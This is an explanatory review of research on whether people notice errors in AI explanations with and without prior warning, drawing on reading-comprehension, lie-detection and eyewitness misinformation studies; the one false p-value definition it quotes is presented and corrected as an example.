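# Forewarned and spontaneous detection of flaws in AI explanations

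## What is the difference between forewarned and spontaneous detection?

Spontaneous detection means noticing a flaw in an AI explanation while using it for some other purpose, such as study, work or an everyday decision, without being told to look for flaws. Forewarned detection means noticing a flaw after being told, before seeing the explanation, that flaws may be present. A flaw here is a false statement, an invalid step or an internal contradiction in the explanation, or a fault in the underlying model that the explanation could reveal. Experiments have measured both kinds of detection. How many flaws readers notice depends a good deal on the situation in which they read, so a figure for one kind may not hold for the other.

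Suppose an AI statistics tutor explains a drug trial's p-value of 0.03 by writing "there is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect". This is false. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. So 0.03 means that if the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. It is not the probability that the drug does nothing. OpenAI warns users about this kind of mistake in a help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which lists incorrect definitions among the things ChatGPT can produce, sometimes in a confident tone.

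Three people read the same flawed sentence from the tutor. A student reads it while doing homework and wants to get to the next question. A participant in an experiment reads it a minute after a researcher has mentioned that some of the explanations may contain errors. A reviewer reads it because a company is paying for a list of the tutor's mistakes. The reviewer would probably find the flaw most often, and the student least often.

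Even the reviewer might miss the error, though. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and related misreadings among students, clinicians, researchers and people who teach statistical methods. A reviewer who shares the misconception can search at length and still pass the sentence as correct, because warnings and instructions change how people read but don't usually teach them the statistics they lack.

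### From no mention to a specific cue

Between the student and the reviewer lie several other conditions. The table puts them in rough order of how much help the reader gets.

| Condition | What the reader sees or hears | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of errors | Nothing about accuracy; the reader has a task of their own | Nothing (the baseline) |
| Standing disclaimer | A permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" beside every answer | A faint expectation of error |
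| General warning | A message that errors are possible, without their kind or place | A fresh expectation of error |
| Invitation to report problems | A request or button for reporting anything wrong, perhaps with a payment | A motive to act on doubts |
| Instructed search | An assignment to find the flaws | A new goal in place of the reader's own |
| Specific cue | Information about the kind or place of likely errors | Knowledge of where to look |

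The baseline is hard to build because almost anything a researcher says about accuracy can make participants think of errors. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the brief. The researchers promised a £0.20 bonus for careful answers but never used the word "error" in the instructions, and they paid everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. Anyone who noticed a broken requirement therefore did so spontaneously. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies truth-default theory, an account of how people judge honesty, to AI. According to the theory, people do not consider whether what they read is true without some trigger, and even a stray remark about accuracy could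 be one.

Most chatbot users see a standing disclaimer, which Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested in a randomized trial in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The disclaimer differs from a general warning mainly in how it is delivered. A regular user has seen it hundreds of times, mostly beside answers that caused no trouble, whereas a researcher's warning is new and clearly refers to the material about to appear.

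Experiments do not always fit a single category. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with AI-generated answers, a third of them genuine and the rest containing minor or major fabrications. For one group, every answer carried the tag "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which was worded like a general warning but placed like a standing disclaimer. The comparison group saw no tag but rated the accuracy of every answer on a five-point scale. Someone who has just rated one answer for accuracy will probably read the next with accuracy in mind, so this group's detection was not spontaneous even though it was unwarned. Nahar and colleagues did leave out a question about whether participants already knew the answers, because it would have made both groups more concerned with accuracy and diluted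 the effect of the tag.

Readers who are invited to report problems take on a second task alongside their own. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a real version of the statistics tutor and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 learners worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot as they liked. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, every response had a report button, and learners were told to use it for any issue they noticed and offered a small bonus for doing so. They also had an online textbook and search engines for checking. This set-up made reporting easier and more rewarding than it is for a student at home, who has no such button or bonus.

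When people are told to look for errors, the search is their only task. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI data-extraction tool's answers were right, using the full source text, retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation. The explanations made participants less likely to detect errors even though judging the answers was their task, so being assigned to judge does not stop a fluent explanation from persuading people.

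Unlike the other conditions, the specific cue can be combined with any of them. For example, someone could tell the homework student that this tutor tends to garble statements about probability, then let the student continue with the homework. The specific cue is last in the table because it is the only condition that narrows the search. Without a cue, a reviewer with a hundred pages to read has to suspect everything equally.

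Roughly, detection counts as forewarned if people were given a general warning, and as spontaneous if they had only a standing disclaimer. Strictly, a disclaimer could also count as forewarning, since people can learn from it that errors are possible. But a user who no longer reads the disclaimer is in much the same position as one who never had it.

### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

To measure what share of flaws people catch, a researcher has to know where the flaws are. Finding natural flaws is laborious, and there may be very few of them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages the model drafted, or 0.1%. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Five flaws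 are too few for a study of detection, and the count includes only those the tutors noticed.

Researchers therefore often use planted errors, flaws that they insert on purpose. They then know which items are flawed, and they can set the error prevalence, meaning the share of items that contain a flaw. But their choice of errors affects the result. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds of error. Six people identified an answer that broke a stated requirement, and only one identified an answer that contradicted its source. The researchers dropped the contradictions from the main study because so few people would have caught them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, altered 34 of the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos, then discarded eight, keeping only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself. Both decisions are sensible, but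 they mean that detection rates for planted errors describe flaws that somebody considered catchable. The flaw in the p-value sentence might have been excluded.

The hit rate is the share of flawed items that a person flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag. Neither means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

In a hypothetical study, three groups each read 100 flawed and 100 sound explanations. The first group gets no warning and flags 20 of the flawed explanations and 5 of the sound ones. The second group gets a warning that makes it more discerning, and it flags 60 flawed explanations and 5 sound ones. The third group gets a different warning that makes it more suspicious, and it flags 60 flawed explanations and 45 sound ones. Both warnings triple the hit rate, so a researcher who tested only flawed explanations would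 call them equally good. But only the second group improved at discrimination, which is how well people separate flawed from sound items, whatever their general readiness to flag. Its gap between flawed and sound explanations flagged is 55 points, up from 15 without a warning. The third group became readier to flag both kinds, so its gap is still 15 points.

It matters which of these a warning achieves, because most of what people read is sound. At the invented rates, the discerning and the suspicious readers would catch the same three of the five known errors in the 3,617 tutor messages, but the discerning readers would wrongly flag about 180 sound messages and the suspicious readers more than 1,600. No student could check that many, and a student who tried would soon start ignoring the warning or stop using the tutor.

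Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, make the same argument about training people to resist fake news. An intervention that raises skepticism across the board could weaken belief in the false claim that 5G towers cause COVID-19 and also in the true one that vaccination protects against serious illness. Since most people meet more true news than false, they expect the net effect at scale to be negative. (Their "hit" runs the other way from the one here: it is a true headline that a person correctly calls true.)

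### Skepticism, verification and reliance

People flag errors in experiments, but a student doing homework just uses the tutor's sentence or doesn't. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on people who use AI for their own goals, with particular attention to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and schools offer. They distinguish three things that studies tend to treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against at least one other source, and they separate attempted from successful verification. Reliance is whether the response affects the person's decision.

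Skepticism, verification and reliance can each occur without the others, although doubt sometimes leads to a check that settles the decision. The student may find the 3% sentence odd, look at the clock and copy it anyway, which is skepticism and reliance without verification. Another student may check every definition in the textbook out of habit, with no particular doubt about this one. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) allows for such routine checking in its definition of verification, along with the use of other AI tools for cross-checking. A third student may try to verify the sentence, find a page with the same misconception and rely on the flaw more firmly than before. A student who distrusts chatbots altogether may reject the explanation unread, without identifying the flaw, and would have rejected a correct one too.

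Self-reports cannot distinguish between these students. Many respondents to a US survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, say they check AI output, but a person can check often and find few mistakes.

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two routes to skepticism. In the first, something in the response looks wrong because it is implausible, contradicts itself or clashes with what the reader knows. In the second, the reader doubts content that looks fine because they know its type, such as numbers or citations, is prone to error. Real tutoring errors show why the second route is needed. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the feedback on a table of dog and cat owners included birds and fishes, an error readers can spot without knowing statistics.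 Eight other pieces of feedback treated an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, as if it were nominal, with no order. A beginner lacks the knowledge to spot an error like that when it is well phrased. Li found that some of the learners with the chatbot saw no need to check a response that did not conflict with their own knowledge, which for a novice is nearly every response. General warnings don't identify which type of content to doubt, as a specific cue does, and this may be part of why Blanchard and colleagues judge the evidence for such warnings weak and mixed.

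All eighteen studies listed in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. So when people in these experiments act on a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance, it is often impossible to tell whether they missed the flaw, suspected it but could not confirm it, or noticed it and used the answer anyway. A warning might help the first group and a link to a good source might help the second, but neither would do much for the third.

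Some study designs can distinguish these cases. Dong and colleagues had twelve experts score teaching videos alone, then again with the AI judge's scores visible. For the second round, they told the experts that "the assistant can be wrong" but did not mention the planted errors. The experts recorded how far they agreed with each AI score, and could separately revise their own. Low agreement with a planted score shows doubt, and a revision towards it shows reliance. If an expert disagreed with the AI's score but still moved towards it, the data would show both.

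## Do people check what they read or hear when nobody asks them to?

People check some of what they read or hear without being asked. Readers often slow down at a contradiction they weren't warned about, or look back at an earlier sentence. But many never mention the contradiction, and people sometimes fail to notice false statements even when they know the correct facts. The evidence comes from two fields that developed separately. Psychologists of reading have planted errors in texts since the 1970s to test comprehension, while communication researchers study whether people suspect a lie without being prompted.

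### Planted errors in reading research

Psychologists call the reading method the error-detection paradigm. A researcher writes a passage with a problem in it, gives it to someone to read and finds out whether the reader noticed. Researchers assume that anyone keeping track of the meaning will notice when a sentence contradicts an earlier one.

In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, Markman (1979) tested whether elementary school children notice contradictions in essays. They noticed contradictions stated outright more often than ones they had to infer, but even 12-year-olds judged a sizable proportion of essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies to be understandable. Markman could rule out some simple explanations, because the children remembered what the essays said, could draw the necessary inferences and were not generally reluctant to question the experimenter. In follow-up studies,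 Markman had children repeat the sentences, so that they had both halves of the contradiction in mind at once, and warned them that there was a problem. Markman concluded that to notice an inconsistency, a reader has to store both statements, draw any inference that connects them, hold the two in mind together and compare them. Children in third to sixth grade were capable of these steps but did not carry them out spontaneously.

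A child's silence is hard to interpret, though. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, asked twenty sixth graders to act as consultants on stories that other sixth graders had supposedly written. Each of the four stories contained one sentence that did not belong. In a description of a day at the circus, for example, a mother's best dish falls off the dinner table and breaks. In about 41% of cases, the children mentioned the error before the researchers asked any questions. If a child said nothing, the researchers asked a series of questions, starting with "Any comments?" A question near the end, "Are there any sentences that don't fit?", drew out the error in 5 of the 22 remaining cases. In all, five of the nine stronger readers and two of the eleven weaker ones mentioned all four errors.

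Winograd and Johnston hesitated to conclude that the other children could not monitor their own understanding. They listed a dozen other reasons why a reader might not report an error. A child may notice it but not want to criticize, may assume that the writer made a slip, or may expect a later sentence to clear it up. Some children interpreted the story in a way that removed the error. For example, one story set in a church had a stray sentence about a teacher, and some children apparently assumed that the teacher was at Sunday school.

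*Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader* (Baker, 1989) reviewed the research on adults and found that they detect about half of planted problems on average. The rate was lower in Baker's own first experiment, in 1979. College students read six passages carefully because they expected discussion questions. The passages contained contradictions, connectives that did not fit the logic, and ambiguous references. Afterwards Baker told the students that there were problems and asked them to report them, rereading if they needed to. They found 38%, and said they had noticed fewer than a quarter of those the first time through. By their own account, then, they spontaneously detected fewer than 10% of the problems.

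But many of the students who reported nothing had reacted to the problem. Some inferred an extra fact that resolved it, some read ahead for clarification, and some decided the point was too trivial to bother with. They treated the difficulty as something to sort out themselves, which is reasonable when you have no reason to think somebody has tampered with the text.

### Slowing down at a contradiction

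Reports collected after reading can miss reactions like these. Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, therefore recorded what 90 students at the University of Illinois did as they read. The students read history passages one sentence at a time on a computer and could go back whenever they liked, while the researchers logged how long each sentence stayed on the screen. The researchers created each contradiction in the text by changing a single word. In one passage, all industries were privately owned in one sentence, and the government owned the textile industry in the next. All the students expected questions on the content. The researchers also warned half of them that some paragraphs contained conflicting information and told them to evaluate each paragraph for it.

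The students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with something else in the paragraph. When a paragraph's first sentence conflicted with the second, 31% immediately reread the first, compared with 7.5% when there was no conflict. For a conflict over a detail, the figures were 16% and 6%.

Warned students did not read more slowly, look back more often or notice more contradictions during reading than unwarned students. When Baker and Anderson later asked everyone to point out the contradictions, the students found about two-thirds of them and said they had noticed just under two-thirds of those while reading, or a little over 40% of all the contradictions. The figure in Baker's earlier experiment was less than 10%, but its passages included subtler faults, such as a vague reference, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

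If a warning changes nothing, readers may already be checking for consistency, as Baker and Anderson suggest. Another explanation they offer is that everyone was reading carefully to prepare for a test. An eye-movement study by Grabe and colleagues (1987), which Baker describes, partly addresses the second explanation. The researchers told the unwarned readers only that the paragraphs differed in difficulty and that they should try to understand them. Those readers' eye movements changed at the contradictions on the first pass, as the warned readers' did. The warned readers then reread the paragraphs more often, perhaps because they were preparing to report what they had found, but they still detected only 47% of the contradictions.

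So people seem to do some checking without a warning, at least when they are trying to understand a short paragraph. Neither study observed people reading in a hurry to finish another task, such as students with a homework deadline.

Baker and Anderson also collected rare evidence on false alarms. In their main experiment, roughly a third of the answers about sound paragraphs wrongly picked out a sentence as inconsistent. Then 36 students at another university read the paragraphs, marked any inconsistent words and explained in writing what was wrong. They found the planted contradictions about as often as the first group, but correctly passed sound paragraphs only 29% of the time. The difference may be partly due to the different student population and to the required written explanations, which perhaps made people apply stricter standards.

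Some of the false alarms were reasonable. Several students objected to a passage on the Moslem economy because, they said, Moslem society had no serfs or poor peasants. They were checking the passage against what they believed about history, which Baker calls checking for external consistency. The researchers had instead planted conflicts between sentences, which readers would find by checking for what Baker calls internal consistency. A reader who is making one of these checks can miss a flaw that only the other would reveal.

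### Contradictions that people think they understand

Missing a contradiction would matter less if readers felt unsure afterwards, since they might then go back or ask someone. In *The illusion of knowing* (1982), Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein looked at whether readers who miss a contradiction feel unsure.

In their first two studies, the researchers did not tell students to look for errors. Students read a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same size at different distances. A sentence near the end contradicted something that followed from the earlier text. In the first study, 92% of the 24 readers said they were fairly or very certain that they understood the passage containing that sentence. In the second study, the researchers told readers that some versions of the text were difficult, to make it easier to admit confusion, and interviewed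 them afterwards. This time 95% were confident, and nobody reported noticing the contradiction.

The result is less damning than it looks, because the test was hard. The late sentence contradicted a point that readers had to infer from the text, so those who didn't infer it had nothing to compare the sentence with. Many had also rated their understanding of the earlier passages as poor.

In the main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues made the contradictions explicit and put them in the last two sentences of the texts. They told all 94 participants to search for contradictions and gave them a practice text with the contradictions pointed out. Each participant then read three texts, two of which contained a contradiction. Half of the participants read single paragraphs, and half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones.

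The researchers also worded the same contradiction in two ways. In a text on politics, one sentence reported frequent swings in public opinion. In one version, the next sentence referred to "this stability", as if the text had already established it. In the other, the next sentence presented stability as a new conclusion, at the end of an explanation of the findings.

| Text and wording of the contradiction | Readers who found it | Readers who missed it but felt they understood |
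|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, worded as a reference back | 42 of 47 | 3 of 47 |
| One paragraph, worded as a new point | 32 of 47 | 7 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs, worded as a reference back | 30 of 47 | 11 of 47 |
| Three paragraphs, worded as a new point | 18 of 47 | 24 of 47 |

In the hardest condition, about half of the readers missed a contradiction between two neighboring sentences and still rated their understanding as high, even though they were searching for contradictions. Glenberg and colleagues attribute the effect of wording to how readers connect sentences. When readers see a phrase like "this stability", they look back for the stability it refers to and find the opposite. If the wording presents a point as new, they have nothing earlier to match it with, so they add it to what they have already read. Contradictions are harder to notice in longer texts because readers can connect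 the new sentence to more places, most of which don't reveal the contradiction.

If this is right, explanations are hard to check spontaneously because much of their content is new to the reader. However, the experiment cannot show how much the instruction to search helped. Readers found no contradictions in the second study and about 65% of them in the main one, but the researchers had changed both the instructions and the type of contradiction.

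### Having the knowledge and not using it

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The usual explanation is that Moses and Noah are similar enough, as major figures from the early books of the Bible, that people don't look closely at the name. Warning people that some questions contain a wrong name makes the mistake less common but does not eliminate it.

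An experiment that Baker describes shows that people can fail to use what they know to check a text until someone asks them to. Tikhomirov and Klochko (1981) wrote a story that broke basic laws of physics, with rivers flowing up mountains, and gave it to 45 high school students, physics majors, and graduate students and faculty from a physics department. When the researchers asked them to check the grammar and then retell the story, one person mentioned a problem. They next asked everyone to read the story aloud and prepare to retell it again, which should have required more attention to the meaning, but only two people reported the impossible physics. When the researchers finally told those who had noticed nothing to search for problems while thinking aloud, detection rose to 84%.

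The participants had gone through the story more than once before the search, so familiarity may have contributed to the rise. But familiarity is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because a second reading had added almost nothing. People who knew that water runs downhill read that it ran uphill, retold the story, and did not object until someone gave them a reason to.

Tikhomirov and Klochko also measured galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical properties that accompanies arousal. Some participants who reported nothing showed sharp fluctuations as they read the impossible statements. When told to search for problems, all the people who had reacted found them, and none of the people with stable readings did. Baker suggests that those who reacted may have detected the problems unconsciously. They could also have been more engaged readers in general, who would have done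 better at the search anyway.

A student who learned the correct definition of a p-value last term might recite it if asked, yet not notice while reading that the statistics tutor's definition is wrong. A warning could help, because the student already has the knowledge to spot the error. But the Moses illusion suggests that a warning would not always help.

### Do people suspect lies without a trigger?

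In most experiments on catching lies, researchers tell people in advance that some of the statements they will judge are dishonest. Graham's *Deception detection research*, a chapter for philosophers who study testimony, describes this usual design, in which people watch, hear or read a set of statements, typically half of them lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had been forewarned, and found an average accuracy of 54%, barely better than guessing. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that without any prompt people would catch almost no lies in real time.

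Levine set out truth-default theory in full in a 2014 paper. Targow's *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (2020), filed in a California murder appeal, reprints the paper to argue that jurors who had not yet heard the defense's opening statement lacked the context to doubt a witness. Levine's paper defines the truth-default as a passive presumption of honesty, which a listener can reach in two ways. The listener may never consider the possibility of deceit, or may consider it, find too little evidence and go back to believing. In the second case the listener briefly doubted, but nobody could tell that from the listener's final belief.

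People stop believing by default when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a suspicious manner, a statement they already know to be false or a tip from someone else. Levine writes in his summary, *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that without a trigger it does not even occur to people that they perhaps shouldn't believe what they hear. This is a stronger claim than that people have a truth-bias, a tendency towards belief when they judge honesty. Researchers measure truth-bias as the share of statements that people judge honest. In his 2014 paper, Levine predicts that people would believe an even larger share if the experiments did not bring up lying.

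*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) points out that experimenters often hire assistants to pose as fellow participants, and that the real participants almost never suspect them. Detection is "near zero, not 54%". This illustrates how far a presumption of honesty can go, but it is a weak test of whether people check. The participants usually know nothing that would conflict with the assistant's story, so even a vigilant person might find nothing wrong with it.

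In *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019), Clare and Levine tested the central claim more directly by counting how often people judged honesty without being prompted. They reported that such judgments were infrequent, which fits the theory, but the count depends on how researchers record doubts that people may never voice.

Detecting lies also differs from detecting flaws. Honest communication, as Levine defines it, need not be accurate. A listener can believe that a colleague is sincere and still think the colleague has the date wrong. The presumption of honesty therefore doesn't by itself predict that people will miss mistakes, and an AI tutor's false sentence is usually closer to a mistake than to a lie. But people may well presume accuracy in a similar way. Baker and Levine both draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people interpret one another by assuming cooperation, which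 includes trying to say what is true and relevant. A reader who makes that assumption will try to make sense of an odd sentence before concluding that it is wrong.

Levine regards the default as sensible because most communication is honest. The arithmetic comes from a model by Park and Levine, in which overall accuracy is

accuracy on truths × share of truths + accuracy on lies × share of lies.

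A listener who believed everything would judge every truth correctly and miss every lie. Their accuracy would be 50% in a laboratory where half of the statements are lies, and 95% in a setting where one statement in twenty is a lie. High overall accuracy therefore doesn't protect a listener from acting on a lie.

Warnings make people more suspicious. In an experiment published in 1990, Levine and McCornack forewarned people about possible deception, which reduced truth-bias, the tendency to believe others, but did not eliminate it. Looking back on that work and later studies, Levine reports that suspicion raises accuracy on lies and lowers it on truths. The gains and losses roughly cancel out, so people did not get better at telling lies from truths. This would be expected if the judges had little to go on except the speaker's manner, which is a poor guide to honesty.

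Levine thinks people detect lies much better when they can compare a statement with facts they know or can look up. He also thinks most everyday lies come to light well after they are told, through a confession or other evidence. People who haven't been asked to look for flaws may therefore find fewer while reading than over the following week, and a twenty-minute experiment would miss the later discoveries.

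### Does understanding begin with belief?

Levine names the psychologist Daniel Gilbert as one source of truth-default theory. Gilbert's account applies to any statement, whether or not it might be a lie. In his model, which he calls Spinozan after the philosopher Spinoza, people believe a statement as they understand it, and rejecting it takes extra work afterwards. In a view associated with Descartes, people first understand a statement and only then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, a tired or interrupted reader could be left believing something they would have rejected after a few more seconds of thought.

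Tobias Richter, Murray Singer and other psychologists of reading hold that readers compare a new sentence with what they already know as part of understanding it, quickly and without deciding to. They call this validation. If they are right, people should react to a conflict even when nothing prompts them to look for one, provided that they have the relevant knowledge and it comes to mind.

Validation predicts the slower reading that Baker and Anderson recorded, but the result is also compatible with Gilbert's account. A reader might accept the sentence about the government-owned textile industry, notice a problem a moment later and spend the extra time undoing the belief. The total reading time for a sentence cannot distinguish the two accounts because it does not show whether the check comes before or after acceptance. The contradictions in the study were also within the text, so the results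 show readers comparing one sentence with another, which is not quite the same as comparing a sentence with prior knowledge.

Truth-default theory and validation conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different events. Levine's main claim is about whether people think of the possibility of deceit. A reader can hesitate over a sentence, glance back and carry on without thinking that the writer might be wrong, let alone lying. Many of Baker's students seem to have done roughly this when they repaired the faults in their passages, checking some of what they read without coming to doubt the text.

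Levine goes further in the 2021 essay, writing that "the human unconscious is a believer" and that doubt requires activation and effort. The skin responses in the physics experiment conflict with this, since some people's bodies apparently reacted to false statements they had not consciously questioned. This is one small experiment with more than one possible explanation, so it does not refute Levine. But it does make it risky to assume that people who voice no doubt about a statement have not checked it.

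What the reader knows explains much of the remaining disagreement. Baker and Anderson's students slowed down when the text conflicted with a statement they had read moments before. Participants who meet a researcher's assistant believe what they hear, but they know nothing that contradicts it, so even a fast, automatic check would not help them. The same is true of a beginner reading a fluent but wrong explanation, which may be why some learners saw no need to check the statistics chatbot.

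The reader's goal matters as well, even among people with the same knowledge. The physicists who checked a story's grammar didn't need to consider its physics, and almost none of them mentioned it. Baker and Anderson's students were preparing for questions and noticed a little over 40% of the contradictions as they read. The texts were too different for a close comparison, but it makes sense that students preparing for questions would notice more. Some students in Baker's 1979 experiment said they had been reading for the main ideas. They felt they had understood the central theme, and they disregarded the sentence that conflicted with it.

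## What does forewarning do in misinformation research?

A warning given before a misleading account usually makes people less likely to adopt its errors, but rarely protects them completely. Some warnings also make people doubt true statements. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on eyewitnesses. Unlike the student with the statistics tutor, eyewitnesses saw the event themselves, so they have a memory to compare the account with.

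### A film, a faulty account and a test

Psychologists have spent half a century studying how misleading information gets into people's memories, according to *The history of an idea* by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues. In a typical experiment, people watch an event, such as a film of a burglary, and then read or hear an account of it in which the researchers have changed a few details. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event. In an early version from 1978, participants saw slides of a car at a yield sign and later answered a question that mentioned a stop sign in passing.

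The misinformation effect is the reduction in accuracy that the changed details cause in people's answers. Researchers measure it by counting how many original details people get right, how often they report the false ones, or both. They compare these results with answers about details that the account did not change.

The changed details are planted errors, but the test measures memory, not detection. Someone can notice that the account has the wrong sign and forget this before the test, or notice nothing and still remember the right sign.

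Researchers can warn people before they read the account, which is what forewarning usually means, or between the account and the test. A later warning can only change how people use what they remember, because they have already read the account.

Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982) showed participants pictures of a burglary, then had them read a paragraph about it by a police cadet. They warned some participants, either before or after reading, that the cadet was inexperienced and that some of the information might therefore be inaccurate. People warned before reading made fewer errors than unwarned people, though they still made some. Warning people after reading did not help. The forewarned group also read the paragraph more slowly, and Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) report that Greene and colleagues thought these readers were using the extra time to scrutinize it.

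In Baker and Anderson's study, by contrast, warned students read no more slowly than the others. The two results may be compatible, because Baker and Anderson planted conflicts between sentences in the same paragraph, which readers seem to compare even without a warning. Readers had to think back to a set of pictures to catch the cadet's mistakes, and they had little reason to do that until someone cast doubt on the cadet.

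### What a prior warning changes

Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, scanned people's brains while they listened to a misleading summary of a film. Participants first watched 22 minutes of *Rififi*, a film about a jewelry robbery, and took a memory test on 24 details. They then heard the summary in the scanner. It described a third of the details correctly, a third vaguely and a third incorrectly. For example, the robbers in the film tie a rope to an umbrella, and the summary might mention an umbrella, an object or a bucket. Participants then retook the test, choosing from four answers to each question.

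Before the summary, 21 participants were told to answer only from the film, and that the researchers did not know the summary's source and had been unable to verify it. Another 22 received no warning. The table shows the share of correct answers on the final test.

| How the summary treated the detail | No warning | Warning before the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it correctly | 82% | 78% |
| Mentioned it vaguely | 63% | 64% |
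| Got it wrong | 37% | 59% |

The warning also cut the share of false details people chose from 52% to 29%, a difference of more than one standard deviation. The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but with about twenty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest harmful effect.

The scans suggest that the warning worked in two ways. When the summary got a detail wrong, a region in the right frontal lobe was more active in warned listeners than in unwarned ones. Other studies link this region to storing where information came from, so the warned listeners may have noticed the conflict and stored the bucket as a detail from the summary. A second region, on the left, was less active in warned listeners throughout the summary, for both true and false details. Karanian and colleagues interpret this as reduced attention to the summary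 as a whole. Both interpretations are tentative, since many mental processes can activate the same region.

The design also leaves some doubt about which part of the warning helped. The warning cast doubt on the summary and also specified which source to answer from. That instruction could have helped people at the test even if they listened no differently. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that a warning given after the summary also reduced errors.

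### Warnings that come after the account

Late warnings, given just before the memory test, can work, though many people concluded from the police cadet experiment that they could not. In 2013, Wikipedia's entry on the misinformation effect still stated that they did not help. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers on late warnings and found that they removed more than half of the effect.

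An odds ratio measures the effect of the misleading account, and a ratio of 1 means that the account did no harm. Suppose people get 80% of the untouched details right and 60% of the ones that the account changed. The odds of a correct answer are then 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4 divided by 1.5, or about 2.7. In experiments that compared warned and unwarned groups directly, the ratio for remembering original details was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one. For reporting false details, it fell from 4.84 to 2.10.

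Blank and Launay also checked whether warnings shrank the gap only by making people less accurate about the details that had not been changed. On average, a warning raised correct answers about the changed details from 51.5% to 63.3% and lowered correct answers about the other details from 74.7% to 71.4%. The gain was more than three times the loss, and the loss was not statistically significant.

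Some warnings mentioned only that errors were possible, some stated that there were errors, and a few identified the false detail. Blank and Launay could not show that the vaguer warnings were less effective, but few studies had used some of the types. The most successful approach was to explain the whole experiment to participants before the test, including why the researchers had planted false details. This left no detectable misinformation effect, but the result comes from only three papers, and real users of AI will never get such an explanation.

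The type of test also seems to matter. Blank and Launay found that more misinformation remained after a warning when people had to recall details unaided than when they had to recognize them. Smołka and Rubínová (2026) found the same pattern in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*. In their experiment, 309 people watched videos of four similar spying missions and then heard a misleading report of the first. A general warning afterwards reduced false answers when people chose from options, but not when they described the mission freely or answered open questions. The task was unusually hard because people also confused the missions with one another, but it makes sense that a warning helps more when people can see the correct answer.

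Higham, Blank and Luna (2017), in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, come closer to measuring detection, because they asked people which errors they had noticed. Forty-eight students looked at photographs of a staged murder. After each one they read a description that got one detail wrong, such as calling a two-storey house a bungalow. Nobody had warned them about errors yet. Just before the test, everyone read that the descriptions contained some errors. For half of the students, the researchers also printed the questions about the wrong details in red and the other questions in green.

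Students given only the general warning still did worse on the misleading questions than on the others, a difference that the colored questions removed. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when the descriptions had misled them (65%) than when they had just guessed wrong (54%).

Both groups said they had noticed 38% of the false details. Baker and Anderson's students noticed a similar share of contradictions while reading, just over 40%, and people in both experiments were studying the material carefully. The 38% is rough because Higham and colleagues asked after a test that had shown the students the true and false details side by side. Some may have discovered the conflict then, and others may have noticed an error while reading and forgotten it.

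When students with the general warning had noticed a discrepancy, they almost always chose the right answer. When they had missed it, they chose the false detail more often than the true one, even though they knew that the descriptions contained errors. Part of this gap could arise because people notice errors mainly in details they remember well. Another simple explanation is that if only one detail comes to mind and nothing seems to conflict with it, knowing that some details are false gives a person no particular reason to doubt that one.

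### Knowing that something is false and still using it

In the studies described so far, the warned people who went wrong had not recognized the error. In research on the continued influence effect, people learn exactly which statement is false but keep reasoning from it. In a well-known example, people read that flammable materials in a closet caused a warehouse fire, and later read that the closet was empty. They remember the correction but still mention the flammable materials when asked why the fire was so intense.

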